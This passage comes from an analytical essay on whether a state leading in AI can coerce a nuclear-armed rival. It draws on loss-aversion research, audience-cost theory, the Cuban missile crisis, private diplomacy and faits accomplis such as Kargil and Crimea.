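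Suppose nuclear war is worth −1,000, as in the earlier example, and the disputed item is worth 10 to each side. The AI leader's critical risk is about 1 per cent, and so is the target's if it weighs gains and losses equally. If the target counts the loss double, yielding is worth −20 to it, and its critical risk rises to 20 ÷ 1,000, or 2 per cent. It should then outlast the leader, even though the item is worth the same to both.

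Nuclear war is a loss too, however. If both sides also count that double, war is worth −2,000, and the critical risks are 1 per cent for the target and 0.5 per cent for the leader. The target's is still higher, but loss aversion has made the leader less willing to risk war rather than making the target more willing, because only the leader is weighing a possible loss against a possible gain.

Other parts of the theory, on how people weigh the size of a loss and its probability, make the prediction less certain. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 estimates of both from 166 papers, covering 52,000 people in 69 countries. By its averages, a loss 100 times larger feels only about 26 times as bad, which would raise the target's critical risk from 1 per cent to nearly 4. But by the same averages, people treat a 1 per cent chance roughly as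 if it were 5 per cent, which brings the critical risk down to 1 per cent or less.

That exaggeration of small chances is one reason people buy insurance, accepting a small certain loss to avoid a small chance of ruin. A government that gives up something minor to end a slight risk of nuclear war does much the same. So prospect theory does not clearly predict that the target will gamble, at least while the risk of war is low. Levy also warns that the usual pattern may break down for catastrophic losses, and that people sometimes treat very unlikely events as impossible. The theory is least reliable in the case that matters here, because no experiment can threaten people with anything like nuclear war.

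### How much more a loss counts

For years researchers assumed that a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. The number came from a 1992 experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman asked 25 graduate students to choose between imaginary bets. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average of 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true average lies between 1.82 and 2.10.

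An earlier version of the same work, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021), used data from 71 countries and regions, though nearly three-quarters of the studies were done in Europe or North America and about half used university populations. A few very high estimates pull the average up, but the median was 1.69 and the most precise estimates clustered between 1 and 2. Almost all of them were at least 1, so researchers mainly argue about how large the effect is and when it appears.

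Smaller reviews have found less loss aversion. One analysis of consumers' brand choices found a coefficient of 1.49. Lukasz Walasek and his colleagues reanalysed the raw data from 17 articles and got 1.31. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) cites Eldad Yechiam and Dana Zeif, who reanalysed the large data set and found a coefficient of only 1.07 for bets with equal-sized gains and losses, in no particular order. That result is statistically hard to distinguish from no loss aversion.

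Part of the disagreement comes from how experimenters ask the question. In a common test, people accept or reject a list of bets, such as an even chance of winning $100 or losing $10, $25, $50 or $100. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, calculated that someone who answered this list at random would seem to weigh losses 3.47 times as heavily as gains, because most of the losses are smaller than the gain. When their participants saw this kind of list, only 22.8 per cent accepted an even chance of winning or losing $6. When the losses were balanced around the gain and the order was shuffled, 50.7 per cent did. Loss aversion returned as the sums grew, with participants weighing losses 1.16 times as heavily as gains when losses averaged $40 and 1.54 times as heavily when they averaged $100.

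The results also depend on who takes part. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) tested a representative sample of 3,000 Americans and found that about half were "loss tolerant", meaning they were willing to take bets that lose money on average. Offered an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, 60 per cent of the public accepted, compared with 28 per cent of students at the University of Pittsburgh. Economists had predicted about 30 per cent for both groups.

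The table applies these estimates to the item worth 10 to each side, with war fixed at −1,000. The AI leader's critical risk is 1.0 per cent in every row.

| Source of the estimate | A loss counts | Target's critical risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman's 25 students | 2.25 times | 2.3% |
| Brown and colleagues, average | 1.96 times | 2.0% |
| Brown and colleagues, median | 1.69 times | 1.7% |
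| Zeif and Yechiam, $100 bets | 1.54 times | 1.5% |
| Walasek and colleagues | 1.31 times | 1.3% |
| Yechiam and Zeif's re-analysis | 1.07 times | 1.1% |

The critics' findings weaken the case for loss aversion less for governments than for people in general. Governments bargain over large stakes, where even Zeif and Yechiam find loss aversion. Chapman and colleagues found it more common among people with high cognitive ability, and senior officials are probably closer to the students in that respect than to the general public. Collins (2019), summarizing another critique in *The case against loss aversion*, notes that some apparent loss aversion may be inertia. Inertia would also help a target resist, at least until the pressure starts, because refusing a demand usually means carrying on as before.

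### Do officials think this way?

Political scientists have given politicians one of Tversky and Kahneman's best-known tests. In it, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme saves 200 people for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Some participants read the options as lives saved and others as deaths, though the outcomes are the same.

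According to Pacific Standard's *Politicians Really Aren’t Better Decision Makers*, a team led by Peter Loewen gave this problem to 154 members of parliament in three countries. The wording made a big difference:

| Share choosing the gamble | Belgium | Canada | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options described as deaths | 82% | 79% | 68% |
| Options described as lives saved | 40% | 34% | 53% |

The wording swayed 515 Canadian citizens slightly less than the politicians, if anything. A government facing a compellent demand has a choice something like the "deaths" version, with a certain loss if it yields and a gamble if it stands firm. But the gamble in the test goes wrong two times in three, and the politicians might have chosen differently if it had gone wrong one time in a hundred.

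*Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017), the academic paper from this project, reports two further habits that would make a government harder to move. Compared with other people, the politicians stuck more closely to policies presented as the status quo and were more inclined to keep investing in a failing course because they had already spent money on it. In *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, Sheffer and Loewen (2019) found the same sensitivity to wording in 440 local politicians in the United States. Reminding them that they answer to the public made them take more risks, but only if they meant to seek re-election.

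*Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?* (Linde and Vis, 2017) found that Dutch members of parliament departed from expected utility in the way prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people did. *How politicians make decisions under risk* found the same when it compared politicians with students. *In a league of their own*, a chapter on Dutch local politicians, found little difference between them and everyone else. Holding office does not seem to eliminate these departures. It is less safe to generalize from one politician answering a questionnaire to a cabinet that argues for days while an opponent reacts. Levy thought this step was a much more serious problem for the theory than any doubt about the experiments.

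*Loss Aversion and Foreign Policy Resolve* examined 100 real disputes that the United States opened under Section 301, a trade law that lets it retaliate against other countries' practices. American officials fought harder and held out longer when they were trying to prevent a loss than when they were seeking something new. But losses tend to come with higher stakes. An industry about to lose a foreign market has workers and lobbyists who depend on it, while an industry hoping to enter one may not. Still, the officials were the ones making the threats, so fear of loss may strengthen the coercer's resolve as well as the target's.

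### When both sides feel they are losing

Any advantage from loss aversion goes to the state that believes it is losing something, and both states can believe this at once. *Prospect Theory and Coercive Bargaining* models disputes in which each side measures gains and losses from the status quo, a fair division, a share that matches its power, or the whole prize. In this model, bargaining can break down even when each side knows everything about the other, which should not happen in Fearon's original model. For example, if one state thinks 70 per cent of a disputed area is rightfully its own and its rival thinks the same of 60 per cent, any division will leave at least one of them with what it sees as a loss.

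Taiwan is an example. American governments say they oppose any unilateral change to the status quo, meaning that neither side should use force or declare a new legal status for the island, which has governed itself since 1949. Chinese officials say the true status quo is that both sides of the Taiwan Strait belong to one China, and that separatists and foreign arms sales are eroding it. The People's Republic has never ruled Taiwan, so unification would give it territory it has never held, but by its own account it would be recovering something the country lost. Levy reads prospect theory as implying that a state trying to recover a loss is harder to deter than one trying to make a gain, and that people adjust to losses slowly. A claim can therefore remain a reference point for generations.

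If Taiwan were worth 10 to each side and both counted its loss double, both would have a critical risk of 2 per cent, so neither would have an advantage. A crisis could then become twice as dangerous as in the ordinary case before either side had reason to back down. By Sechser's rule, an American warning not to invade is still deterrence, but Washington would not have the advantage that a deterring state usually has.

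Reference points also move. Levy describes an "instant endowment effect", in which people get used to a gain almost at once. A state that seized an island last month may already count it as its own, while the previous owner still regards it as stolen. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and soon treated it as home territory. But the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba within weeks of installing them, and its troops left northern Iran after nearly five years. Stakes seem to explain the difference better than length of possession, since Moscow had much less at stake in Cuba and northern Iran than it does in Crimea, where it has a major naval base.

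An AI leader might also see itself as the defender. Suppose the United States is a year ahead and China is catching up. American officials might treat the lead as their reference point and see its disappearance as a loss, even though China would be taking nothing the United States owns. General Groves reasoned in much this way about unfriendly atomic programmes in 1946. A demand that China halt its largest training runs would then feel defensive to American officials, and the leader's critical risk would double to 2 per cent. But the same demand could feel like a loss to Chinese officials, because people can measure losses against what they hope for or expect as well as what they have, and China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030.

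Governments can partly influence which of these views their people hold. Berejikian and Zwald varied how they described the possible results of military action to members of the American public, and found that the wording alone changed how much risk people would accept and how willing they were to escalate. A president who tells voters that the country is about to lose its lead may therefore win support for a tough demand but find it harder to drop later.

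### What a demand can be designed around

When the stakes are equal, loss aversion gives the target about twice the leader's resolve on the best available average, and only 10 to 70 per cent more on the lower estimates. Differences in stakes can be far larger, since a ruling party that gives up power might lose fifty times what any foreign government would gain. Loss aversion therefore explains little of North Korea's resistance, but it could decide a contest over something both sides value about equally.

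This suggests, as a rough rule, that if the target counts losses double, the AI leader has the greater resolve only when it values a concession at least a little more than twice as much as the target does. If the target counts losses one and a half times, the threshold falls to about one and a half. The leader can choose demands that meet this test, as Kennedy did when he asked for the removal of the missiles but not the end of Castro's government.

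Payment can help, and George recommended offering rewards along with threats, but loss aversion raises the price. If a target feels the loss of something worth 10 as a loss of 20, a payment of 10 would seem to cover only half of it, so the leader might have to offer 20. A state that AI had made very rich could afford that more easily than any previous coercer. Money works less well when the concession is military. In *Hawkish Biases*, Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon argue that governments are even more reluctant to concede something that might help their opponent in a later war.

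The leading state can also make its demand early. A government that has only begun to plan a weapon would be giving up less than one that has built it, and has had less time to get used to the idea of having one.

The target's leaders may also be thinking of their own losses rather than the state's. In Linde and Vis's experiment, votes did more than policy to set the politicians' reference point. The rulers of China or North Korea do not depend on votes in the same way, but they depend on a party and an army. They might give up something valuable if they could keep their standing, and refuse a minor concession if it made them look weak.

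## Whether a nuclear-armed state can yield without a public defeat

A government may refuse even a minor concession for fear of looking weak to its voters, generals or allies. Political scientists call the political damage from backing down in front of such an audience an audience cost. A state with an AI lead can make a threat more believable by issuing it publicly, because it would then face audience costs if it backed down, but a public threat may also make it more humiliating for the target to comply.

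### Why a public threat can work

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down loses what is in dispute and also suffers an audience cost, which grows as the confrontation goes on. A leader who is bluffing has reason to avoid a large audience cost, so one who lets it grow is probably serious. After enough public threats, a leader may also come to prefer war to the disgrace of retreat, and a rival who sees this should give way. If both leaders reach that point before either notices that the other has, they fight.

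Fearon concluded that military strength and the value of the prize have no direct effect on who backs down once a crisis has begun, because both governments weighed them before entering it. He expected the government with the stronger domestic audience to be less likely to back down, and thought this would favour democracies.

*Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences* (Slantchev, 2012) lists several assumptions that the argument depends on. One is that threatening a rival does not make conceding worse for the rival. A compellent demand is likely to break that assumption, because the target has to comply in public. Suppose that in the earlier example, where a concession is worth 10 to each side and nuclear war is worth −1,000, anyone who backs down in public loses a further 20.

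| How the AI leader makes its demand | AI leader's critical risk | Target's critical risk |
|---|---|---|
| Privately | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Publicly, and only the leader would lose face | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Publicly, and both would lose face | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Privately, with a secret payment that costs the leader 1 and is worth 5 to the target | 0.9% | 0.5% |

Fearon's model corresponds to the second row, where going public wins the contest. In the third row the two sides are equally matched again, and each will run three times as much risk of nuclear war as it would have in private. The last row shows another way to win, which is to make it easier for the target to yield.

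### Do audiences punish leaders who back down?

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used survey experiments to test whether Americans punish a president who backs down from a threat. Participants read about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. In one version, the American president stayed out. In another, he threatened to use force and then did nothing when the invasion continued. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher in the second version, and people who disapproved tended to mention his inconsistency, lost credibility or incompetence. The penalty was larger when he backed down after fighting had begun. But Trager (2024), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, notes that Tomz found no evidence that displays of force before the fighting made it larger. This fits poorly with Fearon's model, in which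 leaders signal their resolve by gradually raising the penalty for backing down.

Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger pointed out in 2016 that this kind of survey mixes two complaints, because some people dislike the president for breaking a promise and others for threatening war at all. The surveys also tell people about an empty threat they might never have noticed in the news.

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, found hardly any audience costs in real crises after 1945. They found no case in which a public opposed military action, its leader threatened it anyway, and the public then punished the leader for not following through. Leaders usually keep their threats vague enough to back out of. Voters care more about what a policy achieves than about whether it matches an earlier speech, and they worry about national honour whether or not anyone has made a threat.

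One of Snyder and Borghard's cases is the Iranian seizure of American hostages in 1979. In April 1980, before President Carter issued his ultimatum, 71 per cent of Americans already agreed that the crisis made the country look weak and helpless. Carter's warnings against harming the hostages or putting them on trial seem to have worked, even though he gave some of them in private. His public demands for their release failed. Snyder and Borghard concluded that the outcome depended on what he demanded rather than on whether he did so publicly, which the usual view of compellence would also predict.

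Trachtenberg came to similar doubts after studying great-power crises. In Slantchev's summary, he argued that democratic leaders avoid binding themselves with public commitments, and that opponents ignore such commitments when leaders make them. Slantchev replied that these claims fit poorly together, because leaders would have no reason to avoid commitments that did not bind them, and opponents would be foolish to ignore commitments that did. He thought the evidence that opponents ignore commitments was weak, and that some of Trachtenberg's own cases supported Fearon. In 1911, for example, the German foreign minister stirred up nationalist feeling over Morocco, and his government suffered badly when it had to settle for less.

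Doubts about audience costs are mostly about whether they help the side making the threat, and are much weaker evidence that a target can comply without embarrassment. Snyder and Borghard agree that people care about national honour, and a public demand from a foreign rival puts honour at stake whatever the target's government has said before.

### Audiences in authoritarian states

A dictator may find it as hard to yield as a president does. Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that authoritarian leaders face audience costs when members of the elite can act together to punish them and foreigners can see that this might happen. Her statistical analysis of military disputes found that most autocracies generate audience costs as effectively as democracies do. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs require a free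 press, because without one the public cannot reliably learn whether a foreign policy has succeeded. But the audience that matters to a dictator may be much smaller and better informed than the public.

Count Shuvalov's career is an old example. As Russian ambassador in London during the 1878 crisis with Britain, he advised his government not to let British war talk provoke it. At the Congress of Berlin, Russia then gave up some of its gains, and Shuvalov took the blame.

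Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran two survey experiments in China about territorial disputes. Participants disapproved more of inaction when their government had explicitly threatened to use force, much as Americans did in Tomz's research. But they approved of vague threats even when the government didn't act on them, and they approved more of restraint when the government justified it by promising future success. These results suggest that Beijing could retreat from a dispute if it controlled the explanation. A foreign ultimatum would take away some of that control. People may also be calmer when answering a questionnaire about islands than when watching a real humiliation.

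### The Cuban missile crisis

The best-documented case of a nuclear-armed state yielding to a compellent demand is the Soviet withdrawal of missiles from Cuba in 1962. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had sent them despite his foreign minister's warning that doing so would cause a political explosion in the United States. On 4 September, with the operation already under way, Kennedy responded to a Republican senator who had publicized rumours of the missiles. He said publicly that "the gravest issues" would arise if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles on the island.

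When Kennedy learned on 16 October that the missiles were there, he told his advisers, half joking, that he should have said the month before that he didn't care. Because he had said the opposite, he thought doing nothing would increase the risks. His Treasury Secretary asked whether inaction would give the Republicans control of the House of Representatives, and his brother Robert, the Attorney General, later told him he would have been impeached if he had not acted. These worries seem to fit Fearon's theory, but Kennedy would have been in trouble whatever he had said in September, since, as Snyder and Borghard point out, 70 per cent of Americans had wanted tougher measures against Cuba before they knew about the missiles.

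On 22 October 1962, Kennedy revealed the Soviet missiles in Cuba on television, demanded their removal and announced a naval blockade. He called it a quarantine because a blockade is legally an act of war. He did not say what he would do if it failed.

On 26 October Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy suggesting that an American promise not to invade Cuba would be enough. The next morning a second letter, which Moscow made public, also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. Kennedy was willing to give up the Jupiters, which were obsolete, but he didn't want NATO allies to see him trade away a member's weapons under pressure. One of Khrushchev's aides later said nobody in Moscow had considered that publicizing the demand would make it harder for Kennedy to accept. Around midday on the 27th, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed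 its pilot.

That evening Kennedy sent a letter accepting the terms of 26 October, and sent Robert to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, alone. According to Dobrynin's report, published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, Robert said the United States was determined to get rid of the bases, if necessary by bombing them. He said the Soviet Union would then surely strike back in Europe, and millions of people would die. He asked for an answer the next day but called this a request, not an ultimatum. When Dobrynin raised Turkey, Robert replied that the president could remove the missiles there in four or five months but could not say so publicly.

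Khrushchev announced on the radio the next day that he was withdrawing his missiles. The threat and the offer had arrived together, so it is hard to tell which one led him to withdraw. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali found that he was already preparing to settle for the promise not to invade when Dobrynin's report reached him. If so, the secret promise made it easier for him to give way but was not decisive.

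### How the secret lasted

Khrushchev tried to get the promise about Turkey in writing. On 30 October Robert Kennedy handed back Khrushchev's letter, explaining that such a document might surface one day and do "irreparable harm to my political career". Dobrynin (1962), in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin*, reported that Kennedy offered only his word and pointed out that the president had kept an earlier spoken promise to withdraw some American soldiers from Thailand. Dobrynin took the letter back because he thought that refusing would weaken the promise. Moscow had some security, since it could have embarrassed the president by revealing the deal if he had broken it.

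Keeping the promise took almost six months. According to the National Security Archive (2023), Turkey's generals were reluctant to lose the missiles, and Washington won them over with more military aid, early delivery of fighter-bombers and a visit from a missile submarine. It also withdrew the Jupiters in Italy, which Dobrynin and Robert Kennedy had not discussed, so that the Turkish withdrawal would attract less attention. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara refused to tell the official in charge of removing the missiles why they were being removed. On 25 April, McNamara told President Kennedy that the last Jupiter in Turkey "came down yesterday" (*Note from Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, 1963).

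Fewer than ten Americans knew about the deal at first. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) describes how Kennedy misled three former presidents about it by telephone. He also secretly edited a magazine article that accused Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, of wanting to trade bases, as Kennedy himself had just done. In 1970 a former Turkish president told his parliament about a deal, and in 1989 Kennedy's speechwriter Theodore Sorensen admitted that he had cut it from Robert Kennedy's published diary. By then the public had believed for more than a quarter of a century that Khrushchev had simply backed down.

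### What yielding cost Khrushchev

Khrushchev yielded in public, by radio, so Cuba does not prove, as people often claim, that secrecy lets a leader yield with dignity. Secrecy hid the American concession and mainly protected Kennedy, whose approval rating rose from 60 to 76 per cent. Khrushchev could not tell anyone outside his inner circle about that concession, so all he could show the world was the promise not to invade Cuba.

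Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964. In Time's *My Father Nikita Khrushchev's Downfall*, his son Sergei recalled that the charges included the Cuban crisis. Khrushchev answered that they had all made the decisions together. Time's *A Hard Day's Night* described other complaints, including his boring speeches, his shoe-banging at the United Nations and his failures in agriculture. The CIA (1964) collected many explanations that December but could not establish any one of them as the reason. Cuba probably weakened him, but he stayed in office for two more years. The colleagues who judged him were also the people most likely to know about the Jupiter deal, so publishing it might not have saved him.

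Proponents of each main view of compellence can cite the Cuban missile crisis. Those who think a secure arsenal defeats most demands can say that Kennedy asked for nothing vital and still had to give something in return. Those who expect more from an AI lead can answer that the Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles able to reach the United States, that the American navy dominated the Caribbean, and that the Soviets, as the weaker side, gave up more than they got. Anyone who doubts the distinction between compellence and deterrence can point out that Khrushchev said he had sent the missiles to protect Cuba. By his account, they had deterred an invasion, so he could take them home.

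Ellsberg's view that Moscow had less at stake in Cuba than Washington did supports the first reading. But the military balance surely made Khrushchev less willing to hold out, and Kennedy gave up only some obsolete weapons in the agreement.

### The theory of private diplomacy

Shuhei Kurizaki argued for private threats in a 2007 article, *Efficient Secrecy*. He dropped Fearon's assumption that a threat doesn't make it harder for the target to concede. If a public threat commits both governments to their positions, it may start a war that neither wanted. A private threat commits them less firmly but lets the target give way without being punished at home. In Kurizaki's model, a private threat can therefore work as well as a public one, with less danger of war.

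Austin Carson has shown that rivals sometimes keep secrets together. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly flew against American aircraft. Washington found out but kept quiet, because publicity would have brought pressure to widen the war. This shared silence let both governments hold back. A target might yield in the same way, by making a concession that its rival can see but its public cannot.

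A private threat has to get its credibility from something other than publicity. In October 1962, Robert Kennedy could deliver a restrained warning in private because the US navy was already at sea and the army was preparing to invade Cuba. A state leading in AI whose main weapon is an untried cyberattack would have less visible force to back its threat.

The target also has to believe that its sacrifice will bring something lasting. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) argues that a government should accept a public retreat only if it expects the peace that follows to hold. Secrecy makes a lasting settlement harder to believe in, in one respect, because a coercing leader who breaks a private promise never to ask for more loses no face at home.

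### Yielding on AI in private

If a state with an AI lead privately demanded that its rival halt a large training run, the rival's government could comply and blame the delay on an electricity shortage, a technical fault or a safety review. Its public would have little reason to doubt the explanation, so the concession would be easier to disguise than most military concessions.

The same excuses would help the target cheat. Khrushchev could easily check Kennedy's promise, because the Jupiters stood in the open and Soviet intelligence could see when they had gone. Kennedy could check Khrushchev's because Soviet crews uncovered the missiles on the decks of departing ships. An idle data centre is much weaker evidence, since the company may have moved the work elsewhere. A trained model is a set of files, and nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy. Inspectors could look more closely,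 but their presence would be hard to hide. The AI leader might rely on its own spies instead, and its advantage in AI might make them very good. But if it accused the target of cheating, it would reveal something about how it knew, and the target would then cut off that source.

More people would also have to keep a secret about AI. Halting a training run affects engineers, chip suppliers and the local power company, and commercial satellites can photograph a data centre. The government could copy McNamara and give the people doing the work a false reason. They might believe it for months, but the secret is less likely to last 25 years, particularly if AI makes it easier to break into archives and search them. That would be a further reason to share Robert Kennedy's reluctance to put anything on paper. China, with its controlled press, could keep such a secret better than the United States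 could.

If the AI leader is a democracy, it is the more likely source of a leak, because its president would have won a concession from a nuclear-armed rival and be unable to mention it at the next election. Kennedy kept quiet about what he had given but took credit for what he had won. An AI leader that wanted to spare its target a public defeat would also have to forgo credit for the concession it won.

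Private ownership makes it harder to yield quietly. The Jupiters belonged to governments, but private firms own most of the leading AI systems, and the target's government might have no legal power to stop them without a public order. A firm that stopped would lose money and want compensation, much as Turkey did, and investors would ask why its new model was late. If several firms were competing, the government would have to persuade all of them, and each would wonder whether the others had really stopped. But a concession is easier to hide in a firm than in a ministry, because few people assume that a foreign power is responsible when a company postpones a product.

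Even if the public never learned of a concession, the audience Weeks described would remain, because senior officials and generals would know what their leader had given away, as Khrushchev's colleagues did. Some of them might object more strongly to a secret surrender than to an open bargain, because the leader would have no public achievement to offset it.

For concessions that are hard to verify in secret, it may work better for the target to yield in public under terms that look equal. The AI leader could accept the same limit itself, or let the target announce the limit as its own proposal. It could also give up something it values little, as Kennedy did with the Jupiters, but in public rather than in secret, so that the target's government has something to show. Weiss and Dafoe's results suggest that a Chinese government could make such a settlement popular by presenting it as a step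 towards later success. However, an equal limit also binds the AI leader, and if the leader wants the concession in order to stay ahead, the terms its rival could accept with dignity may be the ones it least wants to offer.

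## Whether acting first can replace making a demand

An AI leader that doesn't want to offer such terms could take what it wants, or make the change itself, without first making a demand. Its rival would then have to accept the result or escalate. Diplomats call this a fait accompli.

Unlike a compellent threat, a fait accompli succeeds if the target does nothing. In *Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, Hastey points out that it works like a deterrent threat in this respect. Once the acting state has its gain, it only has to discourage the target from trying to undo it. *Salami Tactics* (2021) quotes the political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing on this reversal of roles: "The former defender is now the potential challenger."

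### The last clear chance

Schelling explained the advantage with a phrase from accident law, the "last clear chance." Under an old rule, a careless person who got hurt could still win damages if the other party had the last clear chance to prevent the accident and didn't take it. Schelling thought that when both sides dread a collision, the side that arranges things to its liking and leaves the other the last clear chance to avoid it often has the advantage. The driver parked across the road does this by staying where he is, while a state that carries out a fait accompli does it by taking a new position.

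The acting state often gains only a little and may repeat the move, a method known as salami tactics. Schelling joked that a child must have invented it. A child who is told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades about, and each step is not much worse than what his parents have just allowed.

Acting first does not change the stakes. If nuclear war is again worth −1,000 and the disputed item 10 to each side, both critical risks stay at about 1 per cent whoever holds the item. But an AI leader that has already seized the item can leave the target to risk war to get it back. This helps the leader if governments hesitate to begin a crisis, but it helps much less if the target cares more about the item than the leader does.

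### How states take territory

Dan Altman, an American political scientist, has collected the best evidence on how often this works. By Hastey's account of Altman's figures, states seized territory by fait accompli in 105 disputes between 1918 and 2015 and relied on coercive threats in only 12. Altman also found that for half a century no state had made another cede territory by threat without first sending in its forces. Germany used both methods on Czechoslovakia in 1938, when it got the Sudetenland by threatening war and then, without asking, took more than the Munich Agreement allowed.

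This count records which methods states used, so it doesn't show that a threat would have failed in the 105 disputes. A state that can simply take an island doesn't need to threaten anyone for it. Land is also the easiest thing to take without the owner's cooperation. Threats may do better when governments want other things, since many of the threats in Sechser's wider count succeeded.

Most seizures are cautious. Altman's (2015) thesis, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, found that two-thirds were in grey areas, such as ambiguous borders or islands between two countries, where a grab is less likely to provoke war. His 2026 book *Taking Territory*, which Zeringue (2026) describes, draws on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. Before 1945, conquerors often started a war and then occupied large territories. Today they more often seize something small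 and try to avoid war, but miscalculated seizures have still set off many of the wars since 1945. In slides for the research firm NSI (2018), Altman judged that a miscalculated Russian or Chinese fait accompli was probably the most likely way for the United States to end up at war with either country.

Ahmer Tarar, another political scientist, published a mathematical model of the tactic in 2016. In the model, a challenger can seize part of what is in dispute, and the defender must then accept the loss or fight. If the challenger knows how much the defender will tolerate, it takes that much and no war follows. If it doesn't know, it must weigh a larger gain against a higher risk of war. According to an essay in the online journal War on the Rocks, Tarar traces the tactic to a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because the parties can't rely on each other's promises. Seizing the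 ground avoids this problem because the state then doesn't need the other side's promise.

Suppose a state with a lead in AI is certain its target will tolerate losing something worth 8, and thinks there is an even chance it will tolerate losing 20. If the target fights, the leader gains nothing and loses 2. Taking 20 then brings 9 on average, slightly better than a certain 8. But if a fight also carries a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war, its expected cost rises to 12, and taking 20 brings only 4 on average. A lead in AI would probably make fighting less costly and so tempt a state to take more, while the target's arsenal discourages larger seizures by making a fight more dangerous. The arsenal gives little protection against the smaller seizure, because the leader expects to make it without a fight.

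### Kargil, 1999

Pakistan tried acting first against India in 1999, a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons. The two have disputed Kashmir since 1947, and a ceasefire line, the Line of Control, divides it. Both armies used to leave their highest posts each autumn because of the harsh winters and return in spring. In the winter of 1998–99, Pakistani soldiers of the Northern Light Infantry crossed the line and occupied the empty Indian heights above Kargil, from which they could shell the road that supplied Indian troops further north. In February, while the operation was under way, the two prime ministers met in Lahore and signed a declaration promising to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

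The plan came from the army chief, General Pervez Musharraf, and a few colleagues, and Pakistanis still dispute how much Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif knew. The generals had a precedent in the Siachen Glacier, where nobody had drawn the Line of Control. India had occupied the heights above it in 1984, and Pakistan had never dislodged it. The generals seem to have expected that India would find the peaks too hard to retake, and that foreign governments would call for a ceasefire that left Pakistani troops in place.

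Herders reported the intruders to the Indian army in early May. India at first thought it faced a small band of militants, and its early patrols suffered badly. It then brought in large reinforcements and began air strikes on 26 May. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee ordered the air force not to cross the Line of Control, and he kept that order in place even after India lost two jets and a helicopter in two days. Infantry supported by heavy artillery climbed at night towards posts at around 5,000 metres and took the peaks one by one.

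Pakistan insisted that the fighters were Kashmiri militants, which made it awkward to reinforce them openly. In June India released recordings of Musharraf discussing the operation by telephone from Beijing. The United States and other leading industrial powers supported India's position that the Line of Control should be restored, and China, Pakistan's closest partner, gave Pakistan little support.

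On 4 July, as Indian troops captured Tiger Hill, Sharif flew to Washington to ask President Clinton for help. Bruce Riedel, a White House aide who took part, later wrote that American intelligence had signs that Pakistan was preparing nuclear weapons for possible use. By his account, Clinton asked Sharif whether he knew this, and Sharif seemed taken aback. Musharraf later denied the preparations, writing that Pakistan's weapons were not yet operational. Clinton refused to link a withdrawal to the wider Kashmir dispute and promised only to take a personal interest in reviving the talks. Sharif agreed to restore the line, and by late July the fighting was over. India had lost more than 500 soldiers. Estimates of Pakistani deaths run from a few hundred to several thousand.

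Pakistan's generals had meant to leave India the last clear chance to avoid a war, but India's response returned that choice to Pakistan. By fighting hard but only on its own side of the line, India could recover the heights without threatening anything Pakistan would use nuclear weapons to save, and Pakistan would have had to widen the war to stop it. Pakistan's nuclear weapons did not let it keep the peaks, but they may have spared it a wider war. In 1965, when neither side had the bomb, India answered Pakistani infiltration into Kashmir by invading Pakistan and advancing towards Lahore. In 1999 it did not invade, though wanting to keep foreign governments on its side was another reason for restraint.

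The ending was also a case of compellence, since Pakistan, a nuclear-armed state, gave up ground under pressure from India and the United States. Like the Soviet Union when it withdrew its missiles from Cuba, Pakistan gave up a recent gain rather than a vital interest. The withdrawal was still a public defeat, and in October Musharraf overthrew Sharif in a coup.

Russia's seizure of Crimea went much better for the state that acted. In late February 2014, soldiers without insignia took over the peninsula's parliament and airports and surrounded Ukrainian bases. Russia annexed Crimea on 18 March after almost no fighting. It already had a large naval base there, and the government in Kyiv was only days old and had no nuclear weapons. Unlike India, Ukraine had no realistic way to take the territory back. According to Colas (2022), in *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, the United States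 has often focused more on deterring invasions than limited land grabs. Ukraine never accepted the loss, and Russia's attempt to take far more territory in 2022 led to a long war.

An AI leader that seizes territory from a nuclear-armed rival should expect an outcome closer to Kargil than to Crimea. Fearon may be right that AI will help armies take marginal territory, but the rival would have strong forces nearby and could fight for a reef without threatening the leader's survival. Surprise may also become harder as surveillance improves. At Kargil, Pakistani troops held Indian mountain positions for months before anyone noticed, which cheap satellites and drones would now make difficult.

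### Denying chips

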